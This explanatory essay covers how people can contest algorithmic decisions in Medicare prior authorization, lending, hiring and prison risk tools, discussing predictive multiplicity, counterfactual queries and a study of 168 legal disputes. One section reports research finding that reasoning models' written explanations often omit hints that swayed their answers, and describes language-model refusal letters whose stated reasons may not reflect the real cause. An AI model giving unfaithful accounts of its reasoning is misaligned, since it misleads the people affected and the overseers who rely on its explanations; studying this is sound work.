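Irene and her doctor first need the coverage criteria the vendor applied, which Medicare publishes as national or local coverage determinations. If the vendor demanded eight weeks of physiotherapy where the rule requires four, they can win by citing the rule, because CMS says that WISeR does not change the criteria.

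They also need a list of the records the reviewer saw. Irene may have had six weeks of physiotherapy at another clinic. If her doctor did not send that clinic's notes, he has to add them to the file. If he sent them and the vendor lost some pages, he can show that the vendor overlooked evidence it had already received.

Finally, the doctor should state what was left out and connect it to the criterion. For example, he could write "She had physiotherapy twice a week from 2 March to 10 April without lasting relief" and attach the notes. This answers the refusal, whereas "The injection is medically necessary" only repeats his opinion. The notes are overruling evidence if the reviewer never considered them.

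For someone like Gene Lokken, the statement should describe the patient's condition on the day the insurer stopped paying. It might record that he could not get out of bed without help and needed a nurse to treat a wound every day. This is a stronger argument than saying that he differs from the average patient, because it directly addresses whether he still needed the care.

Under WISeR, a refusal letter must contain a detailed explanation and instructions for asking to speak with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes. But Irene cannot use Medicare's formal appeals process until she has had the injection and Medicare has rejected the claim. Her doctor must warn her beforehand that Medicare may not pay, so she may have to risk paying for the injection herself. Patients who cannot afford that risk will be missing from the appeal statistics.

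### Reasons written by a language model

CMS lets vendors create their own letter templates, subject to its approval. According to EFF's case page, little is known about how the vendors' algorithms work. If a vendor or insurer uses a language model to draft the reasons for a refusal, the letter may be fluent and medically plausible without showing what determined the outcome.

This can happen because the decision and the explanation are separate steps. Suppose a tool recommends refusing more rehabilitation because a patient has reached her predicted discharge date, and a clinician agrees. The insurer then gives a language model her file and the decision, and asks it for an explanation. The model may write that she has recovered enough to go home because she walked 50 metres with a frame. Her doctor replies that she cannot climb the stairs to her flat. The insurer refuses again because his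 reply did not address the predicted discharge date.

Even when a model explains its own recommendation, the explanation can be misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

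In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one thing is bigger than another and then whether the second is bigger than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such unfaithful answers was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

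The results differ so much partly because reversing the questions reveals only reasoning that ends in a contradiction. The experiment with hints is closer to the case of a refusal letter, since a predicted length of stay in the file could influence a model as a hint does. But neither study tested medical decisions, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

The stated reasons still matter to an appeal. If the letter relies on a lack of physiotherapy and Irene proves that she had it, she has disproved the only justification the vendor gave, even if something else caused the refusal. Her doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and so can also roughly test whether the physiotherapy mattered by adding the notes and changing nothing else. A second refusal would suggest that the first letter was incomplete, although a different reviewer might have reached a different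 view.

To find out what determined the outcome, an appeal body would need the records made before anyone drafted the refusal letter. These include the software's recommendation, the criteria it marked as unmet, the clinician's own notes, and the times she opened the file and signed the refusal.

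## What evidence shows that an individual prediction is wrong

To show that an insurer's refusal was wrong, a person needs evidence about the prediction itself. Internal records can show how the insurer reached its decision, but the decision may still have been right. Freiesleben and colleagues, using a refused loan as their main example, identify which kinds of evidence can show that a prediction is wrong. They find the usual explanations of a model's output too weak.

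### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

The framework distinguishes a person's true features from the recorded ones, and the true probability of repayment from the model's estimate. The table applies it to a case in which Marta's bank has overlooked her second job.

| Symbol | Meaning | Marta's application |
|---|---|---|
| x | Her true features | Income of €3,000 a month, debt payments of €900 |
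| x̃ | Her recorded features | Income of €1,440 a month, debt payments of €900 |
| p(x) | The share of people with features x who would repay | Unknown |
| p̂(x̃) | The model's estimate from the recorded features | 0.73 |
| τ | The threshold | 0.80 |
| y | 1 if she would repay, 0 if she would not | Unknown |

The bank refuses Marta because its estimate of the probability that she will repay, p̂(x̃), is below the threshold τ. Freiesleben and colleagues call the refusal an epistemic error if p(x) is at least 0.80, meaning that at least 80 of every 100 people with her features would repay. They call it a normative error if y is 1, meaning that Marta herself would repay.

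A refusal can be wrong given the applicant's features without being wrong about the outcome, and vice versa. An applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.73 falls below the bank's threshold, so the bank should refuse him under its own rule, although he would probably repay. Another applicant's features might warrant approval, but she loses her job a month later and could not have repaid. Refusing her was a mistake given her features, but it saved the bank money.

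Proof that the applicant would have repaid would be the best ground for reversing a loan refusal, but an applicant who never received the loan cannot provide it. Most evidence about a loan therefore concerns p(x). When the prediction is about the past, as when a student is accused of cheating or a driver of fraud, the person can sometimes prove that it is false.

### Explanations that offend common sense

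Counterfactual explanations are one of several methods for explaining a single output without examining the model's internal workings. Another, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), varies the applicant's data slightly many times, records the model's estimates and fits a simple linear formula to them. The formula's weights show whether each feature raises or lowers the estimate for similar applicants. A third method, Anchors, searches for a short rule such that similar applicants who meet it almost always get the same decision.

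An explanation from any of these methods can look absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records and searched the refused applicants for the one closest to approval. This person had asked for 1,344 in the local currency and would have been approved if they had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, which suggests that borrowing more makes repayment more likely.

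If two people this similar should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal is correct. Errors are also easy to find in this model, which classified 68 per cent of the test cases correctly. Approving everybody would have been correct in 70 per cent of cases, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks.

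Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with an invented model. Each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment, and the bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is at least 0.5. The bank's model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The bank therefore approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75, when it should approve everyone with x of 0.5 or more. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

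| Method | Applicant | What looks wrong | Where the model errs | Decision on the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | x = 0.20, refused | Someone almost identical, at 0.26, gets the loan | It should refuse the person at 0.26 | Correct |
| LIME | x = 0.60, approved | The estimate falls as x rises | Its estimate at 0.55 is 0.90 | Correct |
| Anchors | x = 0.55, approved | Any x from 0.26 to 0.75 is enough for approval | It should refuse the person at 0.49 | Correct |

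The applicant at 0.20 has found a real mistake, but if the bank corrected it, she would still not get the loan and the person at 0.26 would lose theirs.

Common sense can also be mistaken. A bank may lend to someone aged 18 and refuse a nearly identical applicant aged 17, who cannot legally sign the contract. A very high income may indicate risk if it comes from unstable self-employment. An odd explanation is a reason to check how the model treats similar applicants, but it is not enough to reverse the decision.

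### Corrected inputs that change the outcome

The evidence is much stronger if the applicant proves that a recorded feature is false and correcting it changes the model's decision. Marta's score rises from 0.73 to 0.86 when the bank enters both jobs. The argument assumes that the model gives the right decision on correct data. The bank can hardly deny this, because it would then have no reason to trust the refusal either.

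The corrected input has to change the outcome as well as the score. If Marta's second job paid only €260 a month, her income would be €1,700 and her score 0.77, below the 0.80 she needs. The bank would have the wrong income on file but would still be right to refuse her by its own rule, because she needs an income of at least €2,000 to reach 0.80. She could not know this without a rerun. For the same reason, Glenn Rodríguez had to estimate a hidden weight from other prisoners' forms.

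Sometimes the true value is uncertain. A self-employed applicant with the same debts might earn between €1,800 and €2,400 in a typical month, which gives scores from 0.78 to 0.83. The bank and the applicant then have to agree on how to measure her income before a rerun can show whether the prediction was wrong.

### When equally good models disagree

A bank that builds a model could reasonably have made many choices differently, such as which past loans to include and which random numbers to start the calculation from. Other choices would have produced models that were equally accurate overall but made different predictions for some applicants, which is called predictive multiplicity.

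Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, Nadia, and every record about her is correct. The bank's analysts then build 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate. For Nadia, 60 of the models output a refusal and 40 output an approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues derive a minimum chance of error from such a split. Pick one of the 100 models at random. If Nadia's features warrant approval, the model is wrong if it refuses, which has a probability of 0.60. If her features warrant refusal, it is wrong if it approves, which has a probability of 0.40. Nobody knows which of these is the case, but the chance of error is at least the smaller number either way:

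chance that a random model is wrong about Nadia ≥ min(0.60, 0.40) = 0.40

The 40 per cent bound covers all the decisions a random model might make about Nadia, including approvals, so it does not show that her refusal has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Nadia already knows that the bank's model refused her, and that refusal is wrong only if her features warrant approval.

Suppose there is only a 5 per cent chance that approval is the right decision. Of 100 models drawn at random, about 60 would produce a refusal, and 3 of those refusals would be wrong. The other 40 would produce an approval, and 38 of those approvals would be wrong. A randomly drawn model therefore errs 41 per cent of the time, as the bound requires, but only 5 per cent of the refusals are wrong.

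| Chance that Nadia's features warrant approval | Chance that a random model is wrong | Chance that her refusal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% | 80% |

Nadia cannot tell from the split alone which row she is in. The majority for refusal counts slightly against her, though the models learned from similar data, so their predictions are not independent. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) also distinguishes multiplicity, which concerns whether an equally valid model could have given a different prediction, from whether the prediction is correct. Because models can share a bias, all 100 could refuse Nadia and be wrong, even though the bound would then be zero.

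Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision, but on its own it seems better suited to triggering a review. The bank can no longer defend the refusal by citing its model's accuracy, because 40 equally accurate models would have approved Nadia, but the bank also has no proof that approval is right.

The reviewer should look at the estimates as well as the votes. If the estimates all lie between 0.78 and 0.82, Nadia is a borderline case, and the bank has to decide whether to give her the benefit of the doubt. If they range from 0.50 to 0.95, the bank has little useful information about her and should ask for more. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) likewise notes that disagreement among good models may mean a case is inherently difficult.

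The bound also requires that the bank have no good reason to prefer the model it used, and that it choose the comparison models without looking at Nadia's data. The bank also needs to compare enough models. If equally good models split evenly and the bank compares only two, they will agree half the time, which would wrongly suggest that there is no conflict.

### How often good models disagree

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a constructed example with 100 people in four groups of 25. Each of four models is wrong about a different group and right about everyone else, so all four are 75 per cent accurate. Any two models disagree about 50 people, and for each of the 100 people, one model disagrees with the other three.

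Two models can give opposite yes-or-no predictions for the same person only if one is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. With error rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the limit is 21 per cent. Real models disagree less because their errors overlap. Marx and colleagues searched for competing models on a public set of COMPAS records. One that was 1 per cent less accurate than the best model gave different predictions from it for over 17 per cent of people. Across all such models, the choice of model affected the predictions for 44 per cent of people.

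A more recent study of a prison tool found less conflict between models. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to predict whether people will return to prison within five years of release. They built 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent of the people.

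That is far better than the worst case under Singh and Castillo's formula, in which 78 models that are each right 65 per cent of the time agree on average only 54 per cent of the time. The models gave quite different weights to the same features, but most of their disagreements were about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo also required every model to lower the risk score when a prisoner made progress, and to have similar error rates across groups, which left less room for disagreement. But the 78 models are only a sample of the possible models, and others might disagree about more people.

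For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal", because prisoners would not have to find the favourable model themselves. Compared with single models built for accuracy alone, the rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43 to 28 per cent, but it also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. In a group of this size, that is about 200 fewer people wrongly classed as likely to reoffend and about 75 more missed reoffenders.

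The rule may have worked well partly because of the training data. Nobody could yet know which recently released people would stay out of prison for five years, so reoffenders made up about 55 per cent of the training records but only 29 per cent of the test group. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and choosing the lowest score offsets this. The argument for leniency also depends on the decision being punitive. It would apply more easily to an agency stopping someone's benefit than to a bank, which would have to lend to people even when 99 of its 100 models rated them too risky.

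Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, want organisations to calculate a conflict ratio for each person. The ratio is the smaller of the two shares, so Nadia's would be 0.40, and the maximum is 0.50. In one experiment, they created artificial data in which half the cases had outcomes decided by a coin toss, so those cases should have had a ratio of 0.50. But 10,000 models built from the same training data largely agreed even on those cases. Using only 200 models, each built from a different random sample of the data, gave ratios much closer to 0.50.

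A bank could therefore report little conflict by reusing one dataset. It could also object that Frohnapfel and colleagues were too lenient in including models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best.

They argue that the EU's AI Act supports such reporting because it requires developers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons". But the full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer could reply that figures for groups are enough. The ratio would go to the organisation using the system, so the applicant would see it only if another rule entitled her to.

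### Facts the system never considered

Evidence can overrule a prediction even when nothing is wrong with the model or the records. Suppose a bank correctly gives Jonas a score of 0.73, but its model does not use rent payments. He has receipts for five years of rent paid on time. The bank should estimate the probability that he will repay from everything it knows about him, including the receipts. Philosophers call this the principle of total evidence.

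To change the decision, Jonas's receipts must be of a kind that is about 1.5 times as common among people who repay as among people who do not. This is because his probability of 0.73 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the threshold of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. If 60 per cent of those who repay could produce such receipts and only 30 per cent of the others could, his odds would double to 5.4 to 1. His probability would then be 0.84, and he should get the loan.

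This calculation assumes that the receipts add information the model doesn't already have. If the model already uses his record of paying other bills, a good rent record may partly duplicate it. The bank is also unlikely to have the two percentages, because it has never collected rent receipts from its borrowers. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that in practice the applicant has to explain why the evidence matters and then negotiate.

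They also offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but this is true only for some thresholds, such as 0.5. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each appear to have an 81 per cent chance. The bank approves them all, and on average 38 default. If more evidence puts the chance at 83 per cent for half of them and 79 per cent for the rest, the bank approves only the first 100, of whom 17 default on average. It refuses the other 100, of whom 79 would have repaid. The expected number of wrong decisions rises from 38 to 96.

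The extra evidence still helps the bank meet its own goals, which may not include making fewer mistakes about applicants. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good customer. With those weights, the extra evidence reduces the bank's losses from 152 (4 × 38) to 147 (4 × 17 + 79).

Applicants also tend to send only evidence that helps them. Jonas might include his receipts and leave out a letter ending his employment. The bank can allow for this by asking about his job, but it should not ignore the receipts just because he chose them.

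### Letting people put questions to the system

Huang and Grote tested counterfactual explanations against several kinds of mistake. Some of their cases involve a clerical error or a rare illness, but the hardest involve discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs in the United States and did badly on the employers' personality tests. The most useful counterfactual for him would be that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness had lowered the result and did not affect his work. Behm had good reports from earlier jobs, but another candidate with the same explanation might have none.

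Features can also matter in combination. A hiring model might reject an application from a woman who is not white, and still reject it if the employer changes only her race or only her sex, but accept it if the employer changes both. Testing every combination of five such characteristics takes 31 counterfactuals. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones.

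Huang and Grote therefore propose that people ask several what-if questions of their own choosing. In CK's case, the EU Court of Justice suggested that a company could explain a score by showing how different data would change it, but let the company choose the data. Under the proposal, Behm could ask in turn whether a different test result, different work experience or a different race would have led to an interview.

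Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her own habits but not which one is causing it. They suggest that a case worker who knows the system, the law and earlier disputes could help. The case worker might learn of Behm's illness and suggest a query about the personality test. Organisations could also publish which features usually matter most, so that people do not waste queries.

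Rerunning a decision with a changed input shows what the decision should have been only if the new input is true. Marta really has a second job, so when she enters it she tests the decision the bank should have made. Stewart gives the invented example of a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. If she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, she scores 0.71. This shows that the score depends on something closely tied to her age, which the employer should have to justify. It does not prove that she deserved an interview, because she did not graduate in 2011.

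The engineer also changes "25 years" of experience to "extensive" experience, along with some wording about her specialism, and scores 0.64. If both versions describe her accurately, the software has given opposite results for the same person, and one must be wrong. This is stronger evidence than an error about somebody similar, but like a disagreement between models, it doesn't show which result is right. The employer could also reply that the exact number of years is informative. Stewart would let results like these trigger an appeal, but not an automatic reversal.

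### Gaming, model copying, privacy and cost

Repeated queries make it easier to game a system or copy its model, and companies cite the same risks to justify keeping their formulas secret. Huang and Grote note that already privileged people may be best placed to game a system. Answers to the queries might also reveal private information about people in the training data. Limiting the number of queries reduces these risks, but also the chance of finding an error.

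Stewart suggests a limit of 50 queries per decision, run on the version of the system that made the decision. He estimates that 50 queries cover less than 1 per cent of the possibilities for a system with 10 to 50 inputs. The limit protects a complicated model much better than a simple one. RisCanvi uses a standard formula, logistic regression, with 43 features. Someone who received exact probabilities could calculate every weight with 44 queries by changing one feature at a time. Three queries would be enough to work out the whole formula that Marta's bank uses.

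The organisation could make copying harder by returning only "approve" or "refuse", or a rounded score. These results would still be enough for Marta, because her outcome changes when she enters the second job. They would help less with an error that changed a score without moving it across the threshold.

Organisations could also cheat by making their systems behave fairly on test queries and differently on real applications, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties. He cites as a precedent fair housing tests in the United States, in which matched applicants have checked landlords for discrimination since 1968 without widespread gaming. But trained testers usually carry out these tests, so the example also supports Huang and Grote's argument for using case workers.

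The cost depends mostly on such help. Stewart estimates that the testing system would cost a few per cent of what an organisation spends on deploying its software. He expects few people to use it, because American consumers file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, or one for every 25 people with active credit. If 4 per cent of 100,000 refused applicants each needed two hours with a case worker, the work would take 8,000 hours, or roughly five full-time jobs. This seems affordable for a large bank, but refused applicants have more reason to complain than the average consumer, so demand could be much higher.

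### The case for checking institutions instead

Some philosophers doubt that individual explanations are worth this trouble. According to Huang and Grote, Taylor would rather assess a model's effects on society. In earlier work, Grote and Paulo favoured independent bodies that test models before use, much as regulators test medicines. Patients rarely understand how a drug works and rely on experts to establish that it is safe. Karlan and Kugelberg reject a right to explanation. Critics also see a double standard, since institutions do not have to explain their staff's decisions in such detail.

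Independent testing is better at finding faults that affect many people, and it also protects people who never complain. An expert with the software can run thousands of cases, whereas Marta can only check her own. In Idaho, nobody could have discovered from a single budget that most of the state's records were unusable.

But a good test result does not show which people a model gets wrong. Some of them have evidence that no tester would think to look for, such as Jonas's rent receipts. Huang and Grote object that replacing individual challenges with testing would leave people no part in correcting decisions about their own lives. Organisations could use tests to find common faults and appeals to find the exceptions.

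### What 168 legal disputes can and cannot show

Stewart tried to measure how much access to evidence matters by studying 168 disputes. He searched two legal databases for the years 2012 to 2025, reviewed about 800 results, and added enforcement actions by regulators and cases from academic and press sources. He included a dispute if an algorithm had played a material part in a harmful decision and somebody had contested that decision through formal channels.

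Stewart counted access as full if the person obtained the input data, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Access was partial if the person had only outputs or could infer a pattern from them. Success meant a settlement of at least $50,000, a favourable judgment, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Still ongoing |
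|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% | 17 |

Of Stewart's 109 resolved cases with full or partial access, 101 succeeded. All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms, which Section 230, a US law, protects from liability for what their users post. The only success without access came in California, where public and political pressure ended mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

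Stewart also rated the explanations people had received. Among those with access, between 92 and 94 per cent succeeded, whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. All four people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. This fits his argument that an explanation is no substitute for evidence, but four cases is a very small sample.

Stewart did all the coding himself. He recoded 50 cases after two weeks and made the same judgement about access in 47. This shows that he was fairly consistent, but not that another coder would have agreed. The published case list gives 94 successes in 101 cases with access and 1 in 14 without. It records three of the failures as cases without access, but Stewart's text describes them as cases with access. Moving them would change the figures to 94 of 104 and 1 of 11, which still leaves a large gap.

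The way he selected cases is a bigger problem. He took consent decrees, larger settlements and formal findings from regulators' files, and nearly all of these count as successes by his definition. Regulators can often compel companies to hand over evidence, so these cases would link access with success even if access made no difference. In other disputes the success was the disclosure itself, as when a New Jersey court ordered the release of TrueAllele's source code. The list also records CK's case as a success with full access, although the EU court left it to the Austrian court to decide what she could see.

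Stewart acknowledges further selection effects. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people drop claims the evidence does not support. He therefore does not claim that access causes success. To test whether it does, an agency could offer what-if queries to a random half of the people it refuses and have independent reviewers check a sample of decisions from both halves. If access helps, the agency should correct a larger share of its wrong decisions in the half that could use the queries.
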